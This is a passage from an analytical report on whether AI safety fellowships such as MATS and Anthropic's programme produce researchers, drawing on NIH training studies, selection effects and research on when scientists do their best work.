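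The cohorts were not quite alike, since the fifth has published less than the sixth or seventh despite having had the most time. But there is no sign that the ninth was weaker. According to MATS, mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth.

In every cohort with both rows, fellows who continued to an extension published more often than those who stopped. They had about four more months of supported work, which is often when they turned results into papers. They also had their mentors' backing, so they may have been stronger researchers to begin with. The share of fellows who continued rose from 44 per cent in the sixth cohort to 78 per cent in the eighth. Comparing the .0 rows across cohorts is therefore misleading, because the eighth cohort's row contains only the 21 fellows who did not continue.

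A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 provides a partial check. By MATS's figures for each cohort, 39 of the 53 respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts (74 per cent) said they had published since the programme. The May 2026 counts give 76 per cent for the same cohorts. Answering was voluntary, so the survey probably overstated the share who had published, though the later count gave fellows more time to publish. Nineteen of the 53 (36 per cent) reported a paper at a leading conference, about half of those who had published. In the eighth cohort, only 12 of 33 respondents (36 per cent) had published when surveyed, against 59 per cent of the whole cohort in the later counts. This difference would be expected if publishing takes time.

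The 2024 alumni survey covered only the first four programmes, so it is a useful record of how the early fellowships worked but a poor basis for predicting what will happen to a fellow who starts now.

These publication rates look better than those for the doctoral students in the American survey, where 66 per cent of the engineers had published something after an average of perhaps three years. But the fellows' lead is partly the result of earlier training elsewhere, since most of those who answered the 2024 survey already had a master's degree or a doctorate. Both counts can also include papers on which the newcomer was a minor author, since MATS requires only one tracked publication.

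### One fellowship project, and who supplied what

The open-source circuit tools are an example of how much of a fellowship paper may come from the programme rather than the fellow. A language model's internal activity is a huge set of numbers that mean little to a person. Researchers at Anthropic had developed a method that breaks this activity into features, each responding to something recognisable, such as Texas. It then graphs how the features influence one another and the model's answer.

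Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows, wrote a free software library that applies the method to publicly available models. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), they and their colleagues tested the library by repeating one of Anthropic's earlier results. They gave a small Google model the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it most often completed with "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas, which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. To check, they suppressed the Texas features and strengthened the California features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the sentence. The model's most likely answer changed to "Sacramento".

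The fellows made a real engineering contribution. Their library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while earlier open-source tools handled at most 2 billion. It needs only one sentence as input, while earlier tools needed a whole dataset. The fellows and their mentors also trained several of the auxiliary models the method depends on.

Most of the project's other inputs came from elsewhere. The method and the original interface for viewing the graphs were Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic supervised the work, and a separate organisation, Decode Research, built the browser version. Hanna and colleagues thank the fellowship for enabling and supporting the project. The programme now gives fellows about 15,000 US dollars a month for computing,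 which would come to about 60,000 dollars over four months.

Anthropic planned for its first fellows to start in mid-March 2025. If they started on time, the tools were released about eleven weeks later, on 29 May, and the paper appeared at a workshop in November, nearly eight months after the start.

Eleven weeks is very fast, but Hanna was not a beginner. He belonged to a research institute at the University of Amsterdam and had already published on how to find such mechanisms in language models. A software engineer who had never written a paper would probably have needed longer, even with the same mentors and problem.

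### Which milestone these papers show

A fellowship paper is good evidence of a fellow's first output if the fellow was a main author. Hanna and Piotrowski were equal first authors, and Anthropic asked the same of every fellow in its first cohort. The MATS counts suggest that a first publication more typically takes about a year than a few months. Some of that year is spent finishing the work after the main programme ends, and some may be spent waiting for a conference or journal.

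There is some evidence that others build on this work. Outside programmers contributed code to the circuit library, and the web version made it available to people who do not write code. But another open-source implementation of the same method appeared around the same time, so the field would soon have had one without the fellows, though it would have been worse and come later.

Anthropic gives a stronger example. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) after seeing only a handful of attacks. The company says this became a key part of the safeguards it uses when releasing more capable models, so a newcomer's fellowship produced work that changed a decision. But Anthropic chose its examples to attract applicants, and it does not say how many of the 200 fellows did comparable work.

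Citations give a less selective measure. According to MATS, fellows in the sixth cohort averaged between 33 and 38 citations each after about two years. A few highly cited papers can produce an average like that, and a well-known mentor's name on a paper attracts readers. The figures are not adjusted for field. Still, at least some of the cohort's papers were probably read.

None of this shows that newcomers can do research independently. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic, but a person can get such a job by being very good at carrying out other people's projects, as Ziegler did.

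The strongest critics of doctorates accept this point. The former doctoral student lists developing research taste, the ability to generate and judge ideas, as a good reason to do a doctorate, because students are free to try their own ideas and see them fail. Nanda told Wiblin that nobody needs to finish a doctorate and that a student with a better offer should leave. But he also said doctorates are often better than industry jobs for learning to set a new research agenda, and that the field still needs people who can do that.

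A fellowship is probably too short to teach someone how to choose research projects. Even daily feedback from a mentor on a fellow's ideas would add up to only about 85 judgments in four months, a third of what Gleave's student collects, and most fellows spend the time carrying out one idea. A funder who wants more people working on existing projects can count fellows as productive within about a year. A funder who wants new research directions still has to find out whether a fellow can choose a project, since a first paper shows only that they can finish one.

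## Whether short training programmes change careers or select people who would succeed anyway

The high publication rates of fellows could be partly or wholly a selection effect. Measuring what the training adds requires comparing fellows with similar people who did not get a place. The most careful attempts to do this come from American medical research, and the oldest programme studied there is also the closest parallel to an AI safety fellowship.

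### Doctors who did research instead of military service

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, ran the Associate Training Program on its campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Young doctors came for two or three years, worked under NIH scientists and could take evening courses in basic science. The programme was meant more to teach them how to do research than to produce research.

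During the Vietnam War, the armed forces were drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Time at NIH counted as military service, so doctors with little interest in research applied to the programme too. About 20 per cent of eligible graduates applied in 1963, and by anecdotal accounts the share was close to 80 per cent in 1971. This wider range of applicants is useful because it is usually hard to separate the effect of research training from that of motivation, since people who apply already want to be researchers.

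Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, studied 3,075 men who applied to the programme between 1965 and 1975. All had passed a first screen based on transcripts, references and publications, and had been interviewed in Bethesda. 1,929 joined the programme and 1,146 did not. Historians had thought the records of the unsuccessful interviewees were lost, until an NIH archivist found their index cards in 2015. The study followed the men's careers until 2017, when the youngest was 65, and lost track of only 13.

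| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | +17 percentage points |
| Last job was in research | 52% | 30% | +19 percentage points |
| Average number of papers after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | +63% |
| Average citations to those papers | 5,131 | 1,988 | +75% |
| Joined the research elite (for example, a Nobel Prize or membership of a national academy) | 7.7% | 2.2% | +2.5 percentage points |

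Attendees had twice the odds of choosing research, not twice the likelihood, as Azoulay and colleagues say. If 46 per cent of a group would have gone into research anyway, an extra 17 percentage points brings the share to 63 per cent, or about 1.4 times as many researchers. Attendees also wrote more papers, and an estimated 78 per cent more hit papers, using the top 5 per cent as the cut-off.

The economists did not track these gaps year by year, but their figures show roughly when the gaps appeared. Applicants planned to start about two years after medical school. Attendees finished all their training 6.4 years after medical school on average, so the difference in first jobs appeared a little over four years after they entered the programme. The difference in papers appeared at least as early. Between one year after medical school and one year after the end of training, attendees published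 about twice as many papers as comparable non-attendees.

The programme lasted at least two years, but attendees spent only about six months longer in training than non-attendees, because most non-attendees trained elsewhere. The estimates therefore compare training at NIH with whatever the non-attendees did instead, which was often research training at a university hospital.

### What the interviewers might have noticed

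The attendees looked stronger before they arrived. They had already published 1.0 papers on average, compared with 0.6 for the others, and 38 per cent belonged to a selective medical honours society, compared with 26 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating each man's chance of attending from his medical school, internship hospital, earlier papers and other recorded traits. They then gave more weight to men whose attendance or absence was unlikely by that estimate, such as strong applicants who did not attend.

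In an invented example, 100 strong applicants each have an 80 per cent chance of attending a programme and 100 weaker ones each have a 50 per cent chance. Whether or not they attend, 70 per cent of the strong applicants and 40 per cent of the weaker ones become researchers. Then 76 of the 130 attendees become researchers (58 per cent), compared with 34 of the 70 non-attendees (49 per cent), although the programme had no effect. Weighting each non-attendee by the inverse of their chance of not attending counts the strong ones five times and the weaker ones twice. The weighted non-attendees resemble the whole pool of 200, and 55 per cent of them become researchers. Weighting attendees by the inverse of their chance of attending also gives 55 per cent, so the false effect disappears.

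In the real data, this kind of adjustment removed between a quarter and a half of the raw gap, depending on the outcome. But it can account only for recorded traits. If interviewers favoured men for curiosity or stubbornness that wasn't recorded on the index cards, and those traits also helped the men's careers, the adjusted effects are still too large. The economists had no interview notes to check this against.

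The economists looked for a better experiment in the draft lottery, which used date of birth to decide which young men were liable for service. If a bad number had pushed men into the programme, the economists could have compared unlucky applicants with lucky ones without differences in talent distorting the result. They knew the lottery numbers of 1,898 applicants, but a bad number did not make a man more likely to attend. Many had probably postponed their service while they were students.

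Azoulay and colleagues argue that the NIH interviewers could not have learned much about the applicants. Research on unstructured interviews generally finds that they add little to what is on a CV. In 1979, for instance, a decree forced a medical school in Houston to take 50 students it had rejected after interview, and they did as well as their classmates. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, suspected that he owed his NIH place to his literature degree, because his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

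They also checked the numbers in two ways. Interviewers had little evidence for judging applicants who had published nothing before applying, yet those applicants gained at least as much as the rest. In a standard sensitivity test, unrecorded traits would have had to matter about 1.7 times as much as recorded ones to explain the whole effect on papers. That is possible but would be surprising, given how much the records covered.

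Men who stayed three years went on to publish 106 per cent more papers than non-attendees, and men who stayed two years published 49 per cent more. The extra training may have helped, or supervisors may have kept the best men for a third year after seeing two years of their work. Among men who applied between 1973 and 1975, attendees published only about 15 per cent more than non-attendees, a gap that could easily be due to chance, though they were still more likely to start in a research job. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason for the smaller gap is that good research training had become available elsewhere. If they are right, a programme's value depends heavily on what its rejected applicants can do instead.

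The programme probably turned some doctors into researchers who would otherwise have treated patients, though the exact number is uncertain. This effect may not carry over fully to AI safety training. The NIH programme lasted two years, eight times as long as a three-month fellowship. Only 12 men left NIH within a year, and their later output was consistent with anything from half as many papers as non-attendees to more than twice as many, so the study can't show what a few months would have done. NIH also had an extraordinary concentration of talent at the time, partly because of the draft, and evidence from German mathematics suggests that the quality of the people around a young researcher matters a great deal.

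People apply to AI safety fellowships because they want to do that work, whereas the doctors who applied to NIH were mainly trying to avoid a war. Many of those whom a fellowship rejects will presumably keep trying, so a fellowship has less room to change people's careers than NIH had.

### Fellowships for people already committed to research

Postdoctoral fellowships are a better guide to how training affects committed people. The NIH's F32 fellowship pays for scientists with doctorates to do a research project in a mentor's laboratory. Rejected applicants can often do similar work on a mentor's grant, so comparing them with fellows means comparing two kinds of early research career.

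*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000 and estimated that a fellowship led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent. The typical applicant would therefore have published about five papers in that time without a fellowship.

One method was regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. At the time, reviewers scored applications from 100 (the best) to 500. Suppose NIH funded everyone with a score of 180 or lower. Applicants with scores of 178 and 182 are practically the same, so which of them got the money is close to luck. If applicants' later output improves gradually as scores improve, but jumps by one paper at 180, the fellowship probably caused the jump. Researchers do not need to know everything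 about the applicants to use this method, because hidden talent should not change suddenly at the cut-off.

Jacob and Lefgren got about the same answer from an ordinary regression. This is mildly encouraging for the study of the Vietnam-era doctors, because here a method that relies on recorded traits did not go badly wrong. But the F32 applicants had scores from expert reviewers, and no such scores survive for the doctors.

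The estimate applies to people near the cut-off and may be wrong for everyone else. An applicant with a score of 110 might have published just as much on a mentor's grant without the fellowship. An applicant with 350 might have gained a lot from the mentoring, or might not have been able to use it. The method can't estimate the effect for either of them. This limitation matters a great deal to a funder considering closing the programme or tripling its size, but less to one considering adding a few places, which would go to people who just missed the cut-off.

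There is also a dispute about whether the method suits this fellowship. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, interviewed NIH staff and found that they considered how well a proposal fitted their institute's priorities as well as its score. About one decision in eight went against the order of the scores, and in some funding rounds it was one in five. If staff can pass over a better-scoring applicant to fund one they prefer, applicants on either side of the funding line may differ in more than luck.

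Regression discontinuity can work despite some exceptions if the chance of funding still jumps sharply at the cut-off, but Heggeness and colleagues think there were too many. They instead matched funded and unfunded applicants with similar scores and backgrounds, which is possible only because the institutes did not follow the scores exactly. They measured research independence by whether an applicant won an R01, NIH's main grant for scientists who lead their own projects, at least four years after applying.

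| Comparison | Fellows who won an R01 | Others who won an R01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 1996–2008 | 19.2% | 8.8% | 10.4 points |
| After dropping the worst-scored applicants and the smallest institutes | 20.4% | 12.2% | 8.2 points |
| After matching | – | – | 2.6 to 4.6 points |

More than half of the apparent benefit disappeared as the comparison group improved. The matched estimate also depends on the method. An earlier working-paper version, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, put it at 4.6 to 6.1 points. Matching has the same weakness as weighting, because staff may have preferred people for reasons that also predicted success. Some evidence suggests this was not a large problem. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, found that reviewers' scores predicted later independence better than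 staff discretion did, so staff don't seem to have been very good at spotting talent that the scores missed.

A gain of 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points means that NIH had to fund between 22 and 38 fellows for each additional scientist who won an R01. At the 2008 average of about 49,000 dollars an award, that is 1.1 to 1.9 million dollars per additional winner, or more if the average covers only one year of a longer fellowship. These figures leave out the extra papers, but they show how a programme can have impressive alumni and a fairly modest effect.

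Some programmes may have no effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that Russian medical scientists who won a government grant did not increase their output more than rejected applicants did. Combining this result with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small benefit, which the paper attributes to winners who were already publishing frequently and would have kept improving anyway. The grants did not include the mentoring that a fellowship provides, so the result is more useful as a warning about selection than as a prediction for AI safety training.

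The effect on the Vietnam-era doctors was much larger than the effect on the F32 fellows. Hidden selection could explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that most of the doctors had little research experience and an attractive alternative career, while the F32 applicants already had doctorates. AI safety fellowships admit both kinds of people. Ines, the software engineer, is more like the doctors, and a fellow with a doctorate in machine learning is more like the F32 applicants. I expect a fellowship to change Ines's career more, even if the other fellow publishes first.

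### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is selective enough for the same problem to arise. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and used a language model to remove those that clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It then used language models to score the rest, and about 600 applicants for empirical research reached the last stage. There they applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

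MATS's scoring formula for empirical applicants gave half the weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical ability and 15 per cent to soft skills. MATS also cut the research score by 15 or 40 per cent for people whose experience was further from the mentors' topics. The fellows it admits therefore already have research skills, often in a closely related area, and would probably publish more than the rejected applicants even without the programme.

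The internal MATS analysis of who publishes supports this, though less firmly than its accuracy scores of 0.72 to 0.78 suggest. For the eighth cohort, the analysis covered the 21 fellows who had not continued to an extension, of whom 10 had published and 11 had not. A score of 0.78 means that, across the 110 possible pairs of one fellow who published and one who did not, the model ranked the one who published higher in about 85, compared with 55 expected from guessing. With so few people, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 (barely useful) to 0.97 (nearly perfect). The scores for the other cohorts are almost as uncertain.

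The best single predictor in the eighth and ninth cohorts was a score for the applicant's earlier publications, as one would expect if some people publish more than others both before and after a fellowship. The analysis covered only people MATS had admitted. They are more alike than the full set of applicants, so the same features might separate fellows from rejected applicants more sharply.

None of this rules out an effect from MATS. The fellowship could still help applicants who were already likely to publish do so sooner or produce better work.

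### What alumni say made the difference

Another approach is to ask the fellows what the programme did for them, as MATS did in its 2025 alumni survey. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from the mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13).

The written summary next to these counts says that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that people named skills less often. Neither answer was more common than skills, so the summary is defensible only if it means that the answers about reputation and contacts outnumber skills when added together. Résumés, connections and references have 75 mentions between them. But the counts add up to 126 and only 123 people answered the survey, so some gave more than one answer, and the 75 mentions could have come from far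 fewer than 75 people.

It matters to a funder whether a fellowship teaches people to do better research or mainly improves their résumés. Better research skills give the field work that would not otherwise exist, whereas a better résumé may help a fellow get a job that an equally good applicant would have filled. Connections and references have intermediate value, because they can also help an employer find the right person sooner. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that reputation explained the results at NIH, partly because three years in the programme should not have impressed employers much more than two. They also found that attendees kept doing a distinctive kind of research, combining laboratory science with the study of disease, for the rest of their careers.

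The MATS survey is a weak basis for deciding between these explanations, because answering it was voluntary and its job figures look unreliable. It lists 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from the eighth cohort's extension as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent as working at a leading AI company, which is possible only if nearly all of them were counted in both categories.

Even a perfect survey would be limited, because people cannot observe the career they would have had without the programme. Anthony Fauci, who later directed America's national institute for infectious diseases, said that the NIH programme "made" his career and that he would otherwise probably have been practising medicine in Manhattan. He may well have been right, but 57 per cent of the men who did not attend also started out in academic medicine.

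### A comparison that would settle the question

MATS already has most of what it needs for a much better test of whether its programme changes careers. Its last selection stage produces ranked lists of applicants, and in 2026 roughly 480 finalists received no offer. Comparing all of them with the fellows would repeat the selection problem, but comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first person that mentor turned down would remove much of it.

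A lottery would be better still. Each mentor could name two candidates they considered about equally good for the final place, and MATS could draw lots between them. The number of fellows would stay the same, and the loss of quality should be small, since mentors find close calls hard and application data only weakly predicts how fellows perform. The lottery would also balance, on average, the hidden traits that Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out between winners and losers.

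The groups should include everyone in the draw, even winners who declined their place and losers who joined another fellowship. Dropping these people would reintroduce selection bias. If many losers find places elsewhere, the result, like the NIH estimates, will measure how much MATS adds over the next-best option, not how much fellowships add overall. That would help a funder choose between programmes, but not decide whether the field needs fellowships at all.

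MATS should also look up both groups' publications itself, counting forum posts and code as well as papers, rather than rely on a survey, because rejected applicants have little reason to answer one.

The main difficulty is sample size. About 76 per cent of the sixth MATS cohort had published after two years. If the comparable figure without MATS is 56 per cent, then by a standard calculation each group needs about 84 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If it is 66 per cent, each group needs about 320. If 50 mentors each put one place per cohort into the draw, detecting the larger difference would take two cohorts and detecting the smaller one would take seven. Several fellowships could reach these numbers sooner by running the same lottery and pooling their results.

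A simpler version could start now by following the people whom mentors narrowly rejected in 2026, who will have had two years to publish by the summer of 2028. It would require only their names and the mentors' rankings. The evidence would be less convincing than that from a lottery, because mentors may have had good reasons for their rankings, but far better than that from alumni surveys.

Either version should record whether each person produced any output and the date of the first. Suppose 76 per cent of fellows publish within two years, and the people who narrowly missed out reach the same share after three. The fellowship would then have brought work forward by a year without creating any new researchers. Whether that is worth funding depends on how much a year's delay matters. If the others instead level off at 56 per cent, 20 of every 100 fellows would owe their first output to the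 programme. Showing that it also made people independent would require following both groups for several more years, as it did at NIH.

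## When output and the best work come in a research career

A study that followed two groups of applicants for several years would show who publishes and who becomes independent, but it might end before either group had produced its best work. Researchers have studied thousands of scientific careers to see when that work tends to appear. They measure output (usually papers per year) separately from impact (usually citations) because the two follow different patterns.

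### The early peak and the slow decline

In 1953 the psychologist Harvey Lehman pooled data on the careers of scientists, composers, artists and writers, and found that output rose quickly in early adulthood and then slowly fell. Later researchers found the same curve in many fields, and some, including the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton in 1997, built mathematical models that reproduce it. They suggested many causes, such as the decline of mental ability with age or the advantage of a recent education.

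These studies averaged many careers, which can hide large differences between them. If one researcher's output climbs from 2 papers a year to 6 while another's falls from 6 to 2, their average stays at 4, even though neither researcher's output is steady.

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, checked whether individuals follow the curve. They collected the publications of 2,453 professors at the 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. Average output followed the familiar pattern, rising until about five years after people became professors, slipping for another five and then levelling off. This held in departments of every rank, although the more prestigious ones published more throughout.

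They then took the 1,091 professors who had been in post for 10 to 25 years and fitted a line with a single bend to each person's yearly paper count. If b is the output at the start, T the year of the bend, and m₁ and m₂ the yearly changes before and after it, the output in year t is:

- b + m₁t, up to year T
- b + m₁T + m₂(t − T), after year T

Someone with b = 2, m₁ = 0.6, T = 5 and m₂ = −0.2 follows the traditional curve, starting at 2 papers a year, reaching 5 in year 5 and falling to 3 by year 15. Way and colleagues counted a career as traditional if output rose and then fell, the peak came within ten years, and the fall was gentler than the rise. Only 20.1 per cent of the professors met all these conditions. Other professors' output rose throughout, fell throughout, or fell and then recovered.

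Part of this variety is probably noise, because yearly counts fluctuate when someone publishes only a few papers a year. For two-thirds of the professors, a bent line did not fit enough better than a straight one to justify the extra complexity. But the spread is also visible without any model. The peak year for publications was most commonly the fifth, and 42 per cent of professors peaked within their first six years, though every career year was the peak for some.

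These five years start when a person becomes a professor, so adding a five-year doctorate puts the average peak at least ten years after training begins. Some of the rise comes from other people's work. Seventy per cent of the professors were first authors on a smaller share of their papers in years four to six than in years one to three, as they moved from doing research to supervising it.

### Six patterns among Brazilian scientists

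Computer science might be unusual, and a line with one bend cannot show a career that rises and falls twice. *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro, 2023) used an algorithm to group careers with similar shapes, rather than choosing a shape in advance. The study covered 8,493 Brazilian researchers from 56 disciplines, all at least ten years past their doctorates. It adjusted for the growth of publishing in each discipline and measured each person's output against their own average.

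| Pattern of yearly output | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| A single peak | 39% |
| Rising | 35% |
| Falling, then flat | 7.8% |
| Roughly constant | 6.4% |
| Falling, then rising | 6.3% |
| Rising, falling and rising again | 5.5% |

A single peak was the most common pattern, but it usually came later than Lehman's description implies. Nearly 90 per cent of the researchers with one peak belonged to groups that peaked about 12 years after the doctorate. Fewer than 5 per cent of all the researchers peaked early, at around year six, and then declined slowly as Lehman described.

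Many of the careers with rising output are probably unfinished. Output was still rising for 45 per cent of researchers who were 10 to 14 years past the doctorate, but for only 19 per cent of those more than 24 years past it. Sunahara and colleagues found that, in the most senior group, output kept rising for only 9 per cent of the researchers whose output had been rising over their first 14 years.

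The sample may make peaks look later than they usually are. In May 2017, everyone in it held a competitive national fellowship for productive researchers, and a scientist who peaked at year six and then declined would have been less likely to hold one. The American professors only had to still be in their jobs, so they are probably closer to typical.

### How tenure shapes the peak

The five-year peak in computer science comes just before most American universities decide whether to give a professor tenure. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, tested the connection by tracking 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who won tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after.

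Output climbed steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. This held whether people won tenure 6 or 14 years after their doctorate, so the timing of the peak depended on the tenure decision, not on the researcher's age or experience. Graduates of similar programmes who had moved to Europe or joined American government laboratories showed no such pattern. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory sciences, perhaps because professors there have grants and teams of students, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science.

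The comparison groups cannot prove that tenure causes the peak, since different kinds of people choose different jobs. But learning alone does not easily explain why the peak moves with the date of the tenure decision. AI safety organisations have no tenure deadline, so the professors' five-year peak is poor evidence about when new staff at these organisations will peak.

### The random impact rule

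Funders usually care more about when a researcher does their best work than about when they publish the most. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They identified each physicist's most cited paper, counting citations ten years after publication, and noted where it fell in the sequence of that person's papers.

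A scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers they published. This pattern, called the random impact rule, held in physics, biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published. John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

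If a scientist writes 30 papers and each is equally likely to be the best, there is a 10 per cent chance that the best is one of the first three. This rule applies to the order of the papers, not their dates. If the scientist writes those three in the first five years and the other 27 over the next twenty, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best paper appears after year five, because 27 of the 30 papers do.

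Sinatra and colleagues shuffled each physicist's citation counts among that physicist's own papers and kept the publication dates fixed. The timing of the top papers was the same in the shuffled careers as in the real ones. Most physicists published their top paper in their first 20 years, as Lehman might have expected, but the number of papers they wrote each year was enough to explain this. Papers published just before or after the top one were no better than usual.

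### A personal factor times luck

Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model that the rule might suggest, in which every scientist's papers have the same odds of success and those who write more papers have more chances at a major one. The model reproduced the random timing, but it did not explain why scientists whose other papers did well also tended to have better top papers.

They therefore gave each scientist a constant factor, Q:

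citations to a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, a new random draw for each paper from a distribution that is the same for every scientist. An estimate of Q is the geometric mean of a scientist's citation counts divided by about 2.5, the typical value of p. For four papers cited 5, 10, 20 and 40 times, the product is 40,000 and its fourth root is 14.1, so Q is about 5.6. One famous paper makes little difference to the estimate for someone with a long record. If one of 20 papers had ten times as many citations, Q would rise by only 12 per cent.

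Q seems to be stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each, and for 95 per cent of them the difference was no larger than chance would produce. A scientist with a Q of 1.2 can expect the best of about 100 papers to have 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 to have about 250.

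Luck matters more than Q for any single paper. Sinatra and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q on the model's logarithmic scale, so luck accounts for about four-fifths of the differences between papers. It mostly averages out over 30 papers, but a newcomer has two or three. After two papers, an estimate of Q could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, while a researcher one standard deviation above the average has a Q only about 1.6 times the average. A funder who ranks new fellows by citations to their first papers is therefore mostly ranking them by luck.

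Sinatra and colleagues sometimes call Q "ability", but they admit that they don't know how much it depends on education or employer, and that the mathematics would be the same if it measured those things. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), a paper about software developers, repeats this warning. A physicist who spends 30 years at a famous university could have a high and stable Q because of the university.

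A more radical objection is that no personal factor is needed. In an older model, scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations gain more by chance. The original version could not account for the physicists' records, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an upgraded version can. Neither objection affects the timing of the best paper, because both concern what Q is. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same timing pattern in careers that included those of film directors and musicians, where any work was equally likely to be the most successful.

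### Three qualifications to the rule

Even if the best paper arrives at random, good papers may come close together. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that a scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as by chance. It modelled a career as a normal level of quality plus a hot streak, a period when the typical paper is better. Of the 20,040 scientists studied, 90 per cent had at least one streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks usually lasted about 3.7 years.

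The random impact rule still holds because the streak starts at a random point in the sequence of papers. But Q can't be entirely constant, since a streak is a temporary rise in quality, and comparing two halves of a long career could easily miss one. Scientists published no more papers than usual during their streaks, so a funder could not spot one by counting papers. The 2026 paper on software careers cites later work in which streaks tended to follow a period of exploration. That is a reason not to judge a newcomer too harshly for trying several topics.

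Nobel laureates look like a clearer exception, because their prize-winning work tends to come early. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, studied 545 laureates and suggested that this is a selection effect. The science prizes go to living people, often decades after the discovery, so someone who makes a breakthrough at 30 is more likely to live to receive one than someone who makes it at 65. Apart from the prize-winning papers, the laureates' three most cited papers were randomly timed.

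This check doesn't settle the question, because it removes the papers in dispute. The selection explanation is plausible, but the data would look much the same if a few exceptional people did their greatest work young. Laureates averaged almost two hot streaks each, and they stood out from other scientists early. In their first five years, they published nearly twice as many papers as a comparison group and produced papers in the top 1 per cent by citations at more than six times the group's rate. Early papers can therefore reveal an extreme talent, even if they are little help in distinguishing between two good fellows.

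The strongest evidence against the rule comes from Tripodi and colleagues' study of American academics who received tenure. Their most cited paper of the eleven years studied tended to come before the tenure decision, and their share of hit papers fell afterwards. The result held when the study counted only papers on which the academic was the last author, so it did not depend on help from former supervisors. Dashun Wang is an author of both this study and the 2016 paper that proposed the rule.

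Tripodi and colleagues think the tenure deadline may bring out people's best work. Professors also took more risks after tenure. About two-thirds started at least one new topic, and professors' papers combined earlier research in more unusual ways, which may have reduced their number of hit papers.

Selection could produce the same pattern, however, because everyone in the main sample had won tenure. Suppose 100 assistant professors are equally likely to write their best paper before or after the tenure decision. The university promotes 40 of the 50 who have already written theirs and 25 of the 50 who haven't. Then 62 per cent of those with tenure wrote their best paper before the decision, although the timing was random across all 100. The comparison groups, whose members had not all passed such a review, followed the random impact rule.

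### How many researchers leave, and when

All these career studies describe people who stayed in research. Way and colleagues excluded anyone who had quit before 2011, the Brazilian researchers had careers of at least ten years, and the physicists at least twenty. Sinatra and colleagues got the same result with looser criteria, but they acknowledge that their data do not represent young scientists who left after a few papers.

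Many researchers leave their field early. *Changing demographics of scientific careers* (Milojević, Radicchi and Walsh, 2018) followed researchers in astronomy, ecology and robotics, covering more than 100,000 careers over 50 years according to Social Work Today. The time it took for half of a new cohort to leave fell from 35 years in the 1960s to five by the 2010s.

Over the same period, the share of scientists who spent their whole careers as supporting authors, without leading a paper, rose from 25 to 60 per cent. They can have long, useful careers without reaching first output. Fields with large teams need this work, so the figure is not a measure of failure.

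Kwiek and Szymula, who tracked scientists in 38 countries, found slower but still heavy losses. Besides the cohort that started publishing in 2000, they followed 232,843 people who started in 2010. Combining their figures for men and women gives these shares:

| Years since first publication | Stopped publishing, 2000 cohort | Stopped publishing, 2010 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 30% | 36% |
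| 9 | 45% | 58% |
| 19 | 68% | too early to know |

Half of the 2010 cohort had left after about eight years, compared with five years in the study by Milojević and colleagues. That study used the main journals of its three fields, so an astronomer who began to publish elsewhere would count as having left. Kwiek and Szymula erred in the other direction by including only people with at least two papers. Their table omits anyone who wrote one paper and then stopped publishing, so the true losses are higher.

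Some of the gap between the 2000 and 2010 cohorts could come from the later cohort's shorter follow-up. A scientist who paused for five years around 2009 had time to reappear in the data, but one who paused in 2019 did not. The effect is probably small, since only about 3 per cent of the 2010 cohort published as rarely as once every four years, so the later cohort still seems to have left faster.

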